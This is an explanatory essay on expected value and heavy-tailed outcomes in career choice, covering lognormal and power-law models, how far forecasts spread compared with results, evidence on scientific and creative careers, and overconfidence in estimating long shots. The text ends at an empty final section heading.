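# Expected value in career choice when the payoffs are uncertain and heavy-tailed

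## Expected value, heavy tails, and the difference between before and after

People who want to do good through their work often have to choose between a path with fairly predictable results and one that will probably achieve little but has a small chance of achieving a great deal. A doctor who joins an established vaccination programme knows roughly how much good a year there does, while someone who founds a charity on an untried idea may have nothing to show after ten years or may change millions of lives. Economists and philosophers mostly compare such options by their expected value. In *Expected value*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends the same measure as a theoretical ideal, but warns that explicit estimates often go wrong in practice and that rules of thumb may work better.

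The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If option A can lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and their probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ add up to 1, then

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

A disaster rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives, and so does one with a 20% chance of saving 50. "Expected" is a technical term here, since the first rescue will save either 100 people or none, not 10.

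Now take a person with two offers. The steady post will do 10 units of good for sure. The venture has a 90% chance of doing no good at all, a 9% chance of doing 50 units and a 1% chance of doing 2,000. The units could be years of healthy life or almost anything else, so long as they count only good that would not have happened without this person. The venture's expected value is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 0 + 4.5 + 20 = 24.5,

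against 10 for the steady post, so by this measure the venture is almost two and a half times as good.

Many people will hesitate at that because the venture does worse than the steady post nine times in ten, and its median result, the middle one when all the possibilities are lined up from worst to best, is 0. The venture's expected value also depends heavily on a single branch with a 1% probability, which contributes 20 of the 24.5 units, or about 82%. Without that branch the venture would be worth 4.5, less than half as much as the steady post. The case for the venture therefore depends on the 1% and the 2,000 being roughly right, and the person choosing will find those two numbers the hardest to check.

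### Before and after

The venture's ex ante value is 24.5, its expected value given what the person knows when choosing. Its ex post value is what it turns out to be worth, which can be 0, 50 or 2,000 but not 24.5.

Ex ante value depends on what the person estimating it knows. Suppose the big result needs a minister's approval, half of the people who could start the venture know the minister, and the chance of 2,000 units is 2% for them and zero for everyone else. An adviser who doesn't know which people have this connection will still put the chance at 1% and the value at 24.5. An adviser who does know will value the venture at 0.09 × 50 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 44.5 for a founder with the connection and at 4.5 for a founder without it, and will recommend the steady post to the founder without it. Both advisers have calculated correctly. For an observer who could foresee everything, ex ante and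 ex post value would be the same.

This fits the common reading of the probabilities in the formula as one person's degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, the mathematics works equally well with objective chances or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The reading based on evidence is probably the most useful for careers, because it means an estimate can be bad before any result comes in.

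The distinction also matters for groups of people. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on achievement at work, Daniel and Todd ask separately how much past results vary and how much predictions of future results vary. Todd points out in a summary of the review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), that lottery winnings are extremely unequal although every ticket had the same chance beforehand. The same is true of the venture. If 1,000 people in identical positions try it, about 900 will achieve nothing, about 90 will achieve 50 units each and about ten will achieve 2,000 each. Those ten will have done some 82% of all the good, yet each of the thousand had the same expected value beforehand, 24.5 units. In this example the ten had no more talent or foresight than the others, though someone who saw only the results might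 think they did. How closely real careers resemble a lottery is an empirical question.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large outcomes make up a large share of the total. Mathematicians use stricter definitions, and a common one requires the tail to eventually thin out more slowly than that of an exponential distribution, however far out that begins. Daniel and Todd advise against treating the property as yes or no, and suggest measuring it by the top share, the fraction of the total that comes from the best 1% (or 10%) of cases. For a group, the cases are people. For one person's gamble, they are possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so the venture has a top 1% share of 82%, compared with 3.6% for the right-hand half of a bell curve and 5.6% for an exponential distribution.

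The venture is not heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, because it never yields more than 2,000. Daniel and Todd hold that a distribution with an upper limit can still be heavy-tailed for practical purposes. That seems right, because a person deciding whether to take the venture cares about the results that could occur, and one outcome in a hundred accounts for most of the value.

Top shares have drawbacks too. They depend on the population being measured. The same fortunes make up a much smaller share of all citizens' wealth than of billionaires' wealth. Top shares also work poorly when some results are negative, because losses may cancel gains and leave a total close to zero, and a share of that total means very little.

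The lognormal distribution is a standard model of how a heavy tail can arise and how heavy it can get. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when a result is the product of many independent factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. For example, the good a charity does might be the number of people it reaches, times the fraction who stay with its programme, times the benefit to each of them, and so on through a dozen more factors.

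One number, the standard deviation s of the natural logarithm, sets the weight of the tail. A case one standard deviation above the middle is about 2.7 times as large as the median when s is 1, and about 20 times as large when s is 3. The share of the total that the top 1% hold is

Φ(s − 2.33),

where Φ(z) is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The formula comes from the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of the total held by the bottom fraction p of cases. For the lognormal, an appendix to *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives the curve as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s). Setting p to 0.99 and subtracting the answer from 1 leaves the share of the top 1%; the 2.33 is Φ⁻¹(0.99), the point on a standard bell curve that 99% of draws fall below.

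A more intuitive way to get the same result is to weight each case by its size, which shows how the total value is distributed. The bell curve of the logarithms keeps its shape but shifts up by s standard deviations. The top 1% of cases still begin 2.33 standard deviations above the original centre, so when s is 2.33, the shifted curve is centred on that threshold and the top 1% hold half the total value.

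| s | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Mean divided by median | Cases that fall below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 12% | 1.005 | 52% |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 1.6 | 69% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 7.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 90 | 93% |

The mean is exp(s²/2) times the median, a ratio that grows very quickly with s. At s = 3, the median attempt achieves about a ninetieth of the mean, and 93 attempts in 100 fall short of the mean. The label "heavy-tailed" can mislead, as the row for s = 0.1 shows. Every lognormal is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but in this one the top 1% of attempts account for barely more than 1% of the total, a smaller share than in the half bell curve that serves as a model of a thin tail.

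The other standard model is the Pareto distribution, a power law. Above some minimum value m, the probability of a result larger than x is (m/x)^α, where the exponent α is called the tail index. Results ten times as large are a hundred times as rare when α is 2 but only ten times as rare when α is 1, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) gives the mean as αm/(α − 1) and the value at quantile q as m(1 − q)^(−1/α). The top fraction p holds a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total, so the top 1% hold 10% when α is 2, about 22% when it is 1.5 and about 66% when it is 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite and expected value can no longer rank the options in the ordinary way. A lognormal has a finite mean however large s is.

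### High variance is a different property

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely results spread. People often confuse high variance with heavy tails, but Daniel and Todd point out that neither implies the other. The venture has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 199 units. A coin toss that pays 0 or 398 units has the same standard deviation, but its best 1% of outcomes account for only 2% of its expected value. Dividing all the venture's payoffs by a thousand shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 units but leaves the top share at 82%, because the top share depends only on the payoffs' proportions.

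Daniel and Todd illustrate the practical difference with a room that people enter one by one. If the two tallest people so far are 1.75 and 1.80 metres, the next record is much more likely to be around 1.83 metres than 2 metres. By contrast, the first billionaire may well arrive before anyone worth more than half a billion, and may then own more than everybody else in the room combined. The average height soon settles down, but the average wealth can jump with a single arrival, so the people already in the room are a poor guide to it. Past ventures are a poor guide to the next one for the same reason.

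### Why rank options by their average?

The older and simpler argument appeals to the long run. If a person takes the same gamble many times, and the results are independent of each other, the laws of large numbers make it overwhelmingly likely that the average result will be close to the expected value. Always picking the option with the higher expected value then very probably gives the better total. This argument is convincing for a casino but much less so for careers because, according to the article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people choose a career only a few times, and the possible outcomes and their odds differ each time. Someone who tries four such ventures in a working life has a 96% chance of never getting the 2,000-unit result, and would need 69 ventures to have an even chance of getting it at least once.

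The second argument does not depend on repetition. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, those preferences match a ranking by expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome. In their usual form, the axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries, that the preferences never run in a circle, that a small enough change in probabilities never overturns a strict preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of the two the person prefers. The statistician Leonard Savage later showed how to derive the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from a person's preferences. Not everyone accepts that rational people must obey such axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational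 Choice* (2022), an article on rival theories, lists four sources of difficulty: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

Even for someone who accepts every axiom, the axioms fix a utility function only up to a positive linear transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any ranking, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hotter. Other changes can reverse the advice even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. The encyclopedia's example is whether to take an umbrella on a day with a 60% chance of rain. If carrying it has a utility of 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it at home is better, by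 4.4 to 4.

So the axioms do not require utility to rise in proportion to the good done. A person whose utility is the square root of the good done can satisfy all of them, and will score the steady post at 3.2 and the venture at 1.1. The long-run argument, by contrast, does not depend on the exact shape of a person's utility. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *On expected utility, part 1* points out that someone who faces the same choice between money gambles an enormous number of times has reason to pick the highest average each time, provided that they prefer more money to less. But a career choice does not come with those repetitions.

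Ranking the venture above the steady post because 24.5 is more than 10 therefore assumes that twice as much good is worth twice as much. Someone who accepts this is risk-neutral about doing good and ranks gambles by their average alone. A risk-averse person prefers less spread at the same average. 80,000 Hours accepts something close to risk neutrality for lives, and would take a 50% chance of saving 100 people over the certainty of saving 10. Philosophers disagree about whether risk neutrality is the right attitude to the good itself. For money, 80,000 Hours rejects risk neutrality when the stakes are large, because it thinks $10 billion is much harder to give away well than $1 million.

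## How unequal career results are, and how much can be foreseen

The venture's payoffs are invented, but its top 1% share of 82% is about as extreme as the highest shares researchers have found in real careers. The table gives a selection of the shares that Daniel and Todd collected from studies of science, the arts, business and ordinary jobs. All the figures describe results people had already achieved, and several come from a fitted curve instead of a direct count.

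| Result | Population | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity | Companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks on it | 46% |
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, 1958–2008 | Scientists with roughly above-average citations there | 26% |
| Income in 2005 | World population | 21% |
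| Citations over a whole career | Physicists with long careers | 7% |
| Papers over a whole career | The same physicists | 4% |

The choice of population can raise or lower these shares. Adding people who achieved nothing raises the share of the top 1%, because the top 1% of a larger group contains more people while the total stays the same. Most rows in the table leave such people out. The authors in it had already spent six weeks on the list, whereas about 75% of the start-up founders in another of the review's data sets ended up with nothing. But the same quantity often looks more unequal within an elite. The top 1% of Americans worth more than $600 million held 68% of that group's wealth in 2003, while the top 1% of all US households held 34% of the country's wealth in 2010.

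For ordinary jobs, the review estimates that the top 1% of workers produce 3.0% of total output in simple work, such as a mail carrier's, and 3.7% in work such as a cook's, based on a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch. Both figures look about twice as high as they should be. The review also puts the standard deviation of output in these jobs at 19.3% and 31.8% of the mean. If output follows a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so their share is about 1.5% for mail carriers and 1.8% for cooks. The best cook in a hundred therefore does less than twice the work of an average one, and the gap between ordinary jobs and the top rows of the table is even wider than the review suggests.

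Contests that people can enter repeatedly seem to fall in between. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), counted the aerial victories of 1,148 German fighter aces in the Second World War, the federal grants of American computer scientists and biologists, and the Olympic medal points of American swimmers and French fencers. The aces had a median of 16 victories, a mean of 30 and a maximum of 353. The 1,323 computer scientists had a median of 8 grants, a mean of 9.8 and a maximum of 79. The data include only people who had already succeeded at least once. A pilot needed five confirmed victories to count as an ace, so the figures leave out everyone who died before reaching that number.

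### What makes the tails heavy

One cause of unequal results is that the effects of different abilities can multiply. Daniel and Todd cite William Shockley's 1957 speculation that writing scientific papers takes eight separate abilities, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and persisting with journals. Someone who is 25% better at each will publish about six times as much if output is the product of the eight, but only 25% more if it is their sum.

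Multiplying factors together does not always produce a tail heavy enough to matter. If two independent factors each have a standard deviation of 15% of their mean, their product is roughly lognormal with s around 0.2, and the top 1% produce only 1.7% of the total. Reaching s = 1 would take about 45 such factors. For ordinary jobs, the evidence leans towards addition, since a 2017 meta-analysis that Daniel and Todd cite favours a model in which employees' traits add up.

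Scale also makes results unequal. A cook can feed only so many people a day, but a novel or a piece of software can reach one more person at almost no cost. Buyers then have little reason to choose the second-best, so a slightly better product can sell far more than its rivals.

Early success also makes later success easier, because it brings money, good colleagues and attention. That early success may owe a good deal to luck, in which case a small accident leads to a large difference between careers.

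Finally, some work fails unless every step goes right. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a project with 20 steps, a team that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole project 12% of the time, while a team that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. So a small difference in reliability can triple the chance of success. This is also why so many attempts at hard projects yield nothing, as the venture does nine times in ten. Founding a charity probably involves all of these mechanisms to some degree.

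### Lognormal or power law

It would help to know which curve real results follow, because a lognormal and a power law can fit the observed cases about equally well yet give very different odds for rare cases beyond them. The data are seldom enough to tell. Daniel and Todd describe a 2009 study in which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets previously reported to follow a power law. They could rule out a power law in seven. In 16 of the other 17, another curve, such as a lognormal, fitted about as well.

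Even someone who is sure that results follow a power law may struggle to estimate its tail index. The table's figure of 46% for the top 1% of bestselling authors uses an index of 1.20. A second software package, run on the same data, gave 1.08, perhaps because it started the tail at five weeks on the list instead of six. With the lower index, the top 1% hold 71% of all the weeks, and the best author in a million holds 36% instead of 10%.

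Zhukov and colleagues tested the two curves, along with a thinner-tailed one, on the upper part of each of their distributions. The lognormal fitted best in all five full records, but not in some shorter periods. A power law fitted better for pilots who scored their first victory in 1940, when well-trained Germans met less prepared opponents, and for American swimmers after 1980, a period that includes Michael Phelps. The thinner-tailed curve fitted best for biologists who won their first grants between 1996 and 2000, while the budget of the National Institutes of Health was doubling and grants were unusually easy to get. How heavy the tail is seems to depend on the rules and resources of a contest as well as on the people in it, so a tail measured in one decade may be a poor guide to the next.

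### Why forecasts spread less than results

If people in the lottery buy different numbers of tickets, the best forecast of each person's winnings is their number of tickets times the average payout per ticket. The forecasts are therefore exactly as unequal as the ticket purchases, however large the jackpot.

Daniel and Todd give the general form. Let a person's result Y be the product of a factor X, which an observer can measure beforehand, and an independent factor L, which the observer can't. The forecast is the expected value of Y given X, which is

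E[Y | X] = X × E[L].

Luck, L, has the same average for everyone, so that average cancels out when we compare forecasts for different people. If luck has a heavy tail and X, a trait such as intelligence, has a thin one, the forecasts have a thin tail too. X can be strongly correlated with success and still be of little help in predicting who will be the great outlier.

Suppose the logarithm of output is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1 and luck with variance 3, which are independent and normally distributed. The total variance is 4, so output is lognormal with s = 2, and the top 1% of people produce about 37% of it. The forecasts are lognormal with s = 1, and the 1% of people with the best forecasts account for only about 9% of predicted output. The person at the 99th percentile of output achieves about 105 times as much as the median person, while the person at the 99th percentile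 of forecasts can expect about ten times as much as someone with the median forecast.

These forecasts are correct on average, and a funder who backed the most promising 1% would get about 9% of the total. But only about one in eight of the people who finish in the top 1% were forecast to be there. About four in five people fall short of their own forecast, because a few very lucky results pull up the average.

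### What early signs foretell

In real careers, luck may be more or less than three times as important as the predictable part, depending on the field. The best evidence comes from science. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues analysed papers in the *Physical Review* journals, concentrating on 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication, and modelled it as Q × p, where Q is constant for each scientist and p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone.

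A model without Q, in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write, could not reproduce the data. In particular, it did not correctly predict the tendency of scientists whose other papers did well to have better best papers too. With Q included, the variance of the logarithm was 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, the luck term, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variance in a single paper's log citations. If someone knew every author's Q exactly, the 1% of papers with the highest forecasts would get about 3% of all citations, while the most cited 1% get about 10%.

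Luck matters much less over a whole career than for a single paper, because good and bad draws average out over dozens of papers. On the same estimates, if career citations were forecast from each scientist's Q and number of papers, the top 1% of scientists would have 7.0% of the forecast citations, almost the same as the top 1% share of actual citations, 7.2%. A founder who makes one or two large attempts in a lifetime gets no such averaging, so in this respect a founder's career is more like a single paper than a scientist's whole output.

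The timing of a scientist's best work is hard to foresee. Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Sinatra and colleagues tested how well an early record predicts a later one by forecasting physicists' h-index, the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each. They estimated Q from each scientist's first 20 papers and forecast the h-index at the 40th. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the scientists, and for 81% when they used the first 50 papers to forecast the h-index at the 70th. If the model's error margins were right, the figure should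 be about 95%. Ranking scientists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index or number of papers, and number of papers did worst.

Daniel and Todd raise two problems with using this method in practice. A forecast of the h-index partly predicts further citations to papers the scientist has already written, which is easier than predicting new work. The method also counts citations over ten years, so an estimate based on someone's first six years of publishing is available only 16 years after they start. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that their data leave out young scientists who published a few papers and left. The chance of becoming one of the 2,887 scientists included matters a great deal to a student deciding whether to start a doctorate.

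It is also unclear what Q measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) disputes that it has to be talent. In an older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so frequently cited papers gather still more citations by chance. That model conflicts with the physicists' records, but the 2021 paper argues that an improved version can reproduce them without any difference in ability. Sinatra and colleagues concede that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected other characteristics of a scientist, and they leave open how far it depends on education or institution. This hardly matters for forecasting as long as Q stays stable, but it matters more for advice, because a person can raise Q by moving if it reflects the laboratory, but needs to know how their own ability compares if it reflects ability.

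Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the same model to 28 fields in film, music, books and science, using counts of ratings, plays and citations. Luck accounted for about 51% to 56% of the variance in the log impact of a single work in every field. That is well below the 82% for the physicists, and differences in data and in the people included may explain the gap. The film director Michael Curtiz made *Casablanca*, but his Q was only 4.8, against 1,719 for Christopher Nolan, because none of Curtiz's other films drew comparable attention. Janosov and colleagues also found that a person's position in the network of collaborators did not predict their biggest hit.

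Exceptional results seem to be the hardest to predict, though predicting them would be the most valuable. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, found that papers with exceptional long-term impact are the hardest to recognise from their early citations. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that most studies of how people acquire high levels of skill have looked at young and sub-elite performers. Signs that distinguish good performers from average ones may therefore not help identify the best.

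The International Mathematical Olympiad tests some of the world's most gifted teenagers on the same problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, whether or not they went on to do research. Higher scorers were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, published more and were cited more. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics programme.

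Even with a chance fifty times higher, only 0.2% of the participants, about ten people, won the medal. The forecasts also vary less than the fifty-fold figure suggests. Daniel and Todd quote an earlier draft of the study, in which each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 4.5% more citations. At that rate a perfect scorer could expect about six times the citations of someone who scored zero, so the 1% with the best forecasts could account for at most about 6% of predicted citations. Daniel and Todd count the result as evidence that predicted achievement in mathematics is heavy-tailed. That may be true in the mathematical sense, but the tail is light by the measure they recommend, which is the share of the total that comes from those at the top.

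Forecasts are also more accurate when they use a participant's country as well as their score. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than people with the same score from rich countries. Part of this gap comes from a lack of opportunity, which a scholarship might remedy.

Psychologists have long disputed how well tests of general mental ability predict performance in ordinary jobs. Employers observe the performance only of the people they hire, who tend to have similar scores, and their measures of performance are unreliable. Both problems lower the correlation in the raw data, and psychologists disagree about how much to correct for this. Two meta-analyses of much the same studies estimated the correlation at 0.22 and 0.51, and a later one estimated it at 0.65. A correlation of 0.22 would mean that the test accounts for about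 5% of the variance in performance, and 0.65 would mean about 42%. For a cook, the practical difference is modest. The top-scoring 1% of applicants would produce about 19% more than average at the lower figure and about 55% more at the higher one.

Evidence about new ventures is thinner. Daniel and Todd describe a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a fee. Many inventors went ahead despite a bad rating, so researchers could compare the ratings with what happened. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. Poor ratings may have caused some failures by putting off investors, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The comparison records only success or failure, so it doesn't show whether the raters could tell a modest success from an enormous one, which for the venture is the difference between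 50 units and 2,000.

Suppose the 1,000 founders in the earlier example were rated this way, and the top hundred included five of the ten who will achieve 2,000 units. If everyone still had a 9% chance of 50 units, the venture would be worth 4.5 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 104.5 units to a founder in the top hundred. It would be worth about 15.6 units to each of the others, which is still more than the steady post's 10. The steady post would be better for the others only if the rating placed at least eight of the ten in the top hundred. Even with eight, the other 92 founders in the top hundred would miss the big result.

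80,000 Hours suggests that in fields like research, where results are unequal and partly predictable, moving from the 80th percentile of fit to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. In the example where the predictable part has variance 1, moving from the 80th percentile to the 95th multiplies it by 2.2. For the physicists, the factor is about 1.7 if one knows only Q. A fivefold gain would need forecasts with s = 2, as spread out as the final results in the example. Doubling one's expected impact is a good reason to change jobs, but it is a smaller gain than one would expect from looking at the most successful careers.

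### Differences between charities and causes

The writer Brian Tomasik has argued that charities, too, differ less in expected cost-effectiveness than in what they turn out to achieve. In the running example, a venture that succeeds does 200 times as much good as the steady post, but before the start its expected value is only 2.45 times as high.

Uncertainty about how the world works narrows the differences further. Suppose charity A does 1,000 times as much good per pound as charity B if a certain theory is true, and the same amount as B if it is false. Someone who gives the theory a 1% chance should value A at 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11 times B. A donor who hears that one cause is thousands of times better than another could ask whether that figure already allows for the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

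Charities can still differ greatly in expected value, because some work on far cheaper problems than others and anyone can find that out beforehand. A factor that a donor can measure, such as the cost of a treatment, keeps its full spread in the forecasts, like the number of lottery tickets a person holds. The argument applies to the factors that nobody can measure yet.

Citations, equity and medals are also only proxies for the good a career does. A paper with a thousand citations may report something that another group would have found a year later, in which case its author made little difference. Daniel and Todd list as an open question how predictions of performance translate into predictions of altruistic impact. We can't answer it from the numbers above, and the distribution of impact could have a heavier or lighter tail than the distribution of performance.

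### Luck depends on what one knows

Ex ante value depends on what the observer knows, so one could object to calling part of a result "luck" at all. A better test would move variance from luck to the predictable part without changing the people tested. With total variance held at 4, as in the calculation above, the share of predicted output from the 1% with the best forecasts changes as follows.

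| Variance of the predictable part | Share of the 1% with the best forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 37% |

So a claim that results in some field are unpredictable is incomplete without the predictor. For the physicists, a forecaster who knows only Q would assign 4.7% of future citations to the top 1%, while one who also knows how many papers each person will write would assign 7.0%. Daniel and Todd think forecasts for complex, scalable work are often heavy-tailed, because an observer can usually measure many of the factors that multiply together. They call this debatable and say the review made them a little less confident of it.

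The objection is right, but it helps someone choosing a career only to the extent that they can get better information. Some predictors, such as citations that take ten years to accumulate, come too late, and others may not exist. Someone deciding now has to use the forecast that current evidence supports. Confidence in one's own special information does not count as a predictor until it has a record of being right, and most people who turn out not to be exceptions felt sure that they were.

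## Estimating a long shot, and why the best-looking option disappoints

A real founder would have to work out figures like the venture's 1% and 2,000 for herself. The usual method is to split the value of a success into three factors and multiply them:

expected value = chance of success × size of the success × one's own share of it.

Suppose the venture's big success would produce 8,000 units of good, 6,000 of which would have come about without this founder. Her share is a quarter, or 2,000 units. At a 1% chance, the big success adds 0.01 × 8,000 × 0.25 = 20 units to the expected value. The 50-unit success, calculated separately, adds 4.5 units, for a total of 24.5.

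Estimating the size of a success usually requires a model of how the world works, and estimating the share requires a guess about what other people would have done. The chance is the easiest factor to check, because others have tried similar things and there may be records of how many succeeded. A careful estimate starts from the base rate, which is how often people in a comparable position have succeeded, and departs from it only for good reasons.

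### The odds of becoming prime minister

In 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012), Carl Shulman estimated the odds by starting with the whole British population and narrowing the group step by step. He wanted students interested in politics to be able to compare it with research or business.

In 2010, 650 of the roughly 62 million people in the United Kingdom were members of Parliament (MPs), or 1 in 96,000. To estimate the chance of ever serving, Shulman added 906 living former members and a larger number of people who would serve later, for a total of at least 3,100, or about 1 Briton in 20,000. Oxford graduates made up 102 of the MPs elected in 2010. He estimated that about six of the 3,092 people who took an Oxford undergraduate degree that year would eventually serve, or 1 in 500. The course in philosophy, politics and economics, which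 attracts would-be politicians, admits fewer than 8% of Oxford undergraduates but accounted for 35 of those 102 MPs, so its graduates' chance was about four times the Oxford average.

Most of these graduates never run for office, so their careers are a poor guide to the odds for those who do. Shulman looked up 22 former presidents of Oxford's student union and of the Oxford Union, its debating society. Ten had gone into politics in some form, and four of those had become MPs. He assumed that half of the people he couldn't trace had tried and failed, which gives about four successes in twelve attempts.

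| Person | Rough chance of ever becoming an MP |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Britain | 1 in 20,000 |
| Oxford graduate | 1 in 500 |
| Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics | 1 in 125 |
| Former president of either Oxford union who pursues politics | 1 in 3 |

Shulman gave a former president who was already an MP a chance of up to 1 in 100 of becoming prime minister. He gave one still at Oxford a chance of between 1 in 300 and 1 in 500.

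The table shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison group. The last step raises the chance about fortyfold and is based on 22 names. Four successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 65%. The observed rate is probably also too high, because Shulman had to judge decades later who had tried. Someone who sought a party's nomination at 28, failed and went into banking would look like a banker who had never wanted office.

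The estimate also covers only the first of the three factors. Shulman says a case for politics would also have to explain how to use political influence and how much good it could do. He warns that a prime minister has so much influence that the best uses for it might run out.

### Where the venture breaks even

The venture's smaller success contributes 4.5 units. If the chance of the big one is p, and any probability it loses goes to the outcome of 0, the venture matches the steady post when

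4.5 + 2,000p = 10, so p = 5.5 / 2,000 = 0.275%.

A founder who believes the 1% estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of 3.6 before the steady post has the same expected value. But errors multiply just as the factors do, so overestimating the chance, the size and her share by 54% each would use up the whole margin. Few people can estimate any of the three that closely.

Past attempts give limited evidence about a small chance of success. Suppose 100 similar ventures have produced no big success. That would happen 37% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and 76% of the time if it were 0.275%, so the record does little to distinguish the two. It takes about 300 attempts without a big success to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%.

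Still, the break-even point makes the problem easier, because the founder only has to decide whether her chance is better or worse than 1 in 364. Even that can be too hard when the range of plausible estimates includes the break-even point. Shulman's range for a union president's chance of becoming prime minister, for example, runs from 1 in 300 to 1 in 500. If the venture's chance of big success had the same range, the venture would be worth 11.2 units at 1 in 300 and 8.5 at 1 in 500.

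### Middle guesses and hopeful guesses

People estimating a quantity tend to give its median, the value that the truth is as likely to be above as below. When the uncertainty is skewed toward high values, multiplying medians underestimates the expected value. Suppose each of three independent factors is lognormal with s = 1, so the truth has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the guess. The variances of the logarithms sum to 3, and the mean of the product is exp(3/2), or about 4.5, times its median. If the medians multiply to 5 units, the expected value is about 22, and a path that seemed half as good as the steady post is more than twice as good.

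The remedy is to write down a range for each factor and average over all the combinations. But greater uncertainty then raises the estimate. With s = 2 for each factor, the multiplier is about 400, so anyone can make a long shot look good by claiming enough uncertainty. Outside evidence has to limit how good the best cases can be.

People tend to overestimate their own chances. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* gives the example of basketball players in Division I, the top level of American college sport. More than 75% thought they would play professionally but only 2% did, so according to the article they overestimated their chances by over 37 times. The surveys behind such figures support a milder conclusion.

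The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, asks athletes how likely they are to become a professional or Olympic athlete in their sport. In the NCAA's *Current Findings on Student-Athlete Career Planning and Development* (2026), 78% of Division I men's basketball players chose one of the top three answers on a six-point scale. The lowest of those three is "somewhat likely", and a player who chooses it has not predicted that he will make it. The comparison with actual results also depends on what counts as professional. The NCAA's *Estimated Probability of Competing in College Athletics* (2026) reports that National Basketball Association (NBA) teams drafted 3.4% of eligible Division I players in 2024, but that 52% of the same group played professionally in their first year after college, in the NBA, its minor league or abroad. The 78% is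 therefore 23 times the actual share by the narrow definition and 1.5 times by the broad one.

An earlier survey, NCAA's *Division I Men's Basketball Study on Youth Sport, Recruiting and College Choice* (2018), asked about each league separately. Of 2,635 players, 59% thought it likely or very likely that they would play in at least one professional league, which is close to the 52% who did so in 2024. Their estimates for the NBA were much less accurate. About 32% thought they were likely to play there, and among those who had been stars at school the figure was 57%. Even if "likely" meant only an even chance and everyone else gave themselves no chance, the players' average estimate would be about 16%, almost five times the share drafted.

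The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and undrafted players sometimes reach the NBA. But it suggests that people can judge their chance of modest success fairly well and still badly overrate their chance of the top prize. The top prize supplies most of the venture's value, so if the founder's 1% estimate is five times too high, the venture is worth 8.5 units and the steady post is better.

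The same is true outside sport. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, a law review article, describes a study in which 74% of investment fund managers thought they were better than average at their jobs. 80,000 Hours nevertheless has the impression that people trying to do good are more often too cautious, partly because governments and charities punish failure more than they reward success. Those incentives are a reason to think that institutions fund too few long shots, but they are weaker evidence that individuals underrate their own odds.

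### The optimizer's curse

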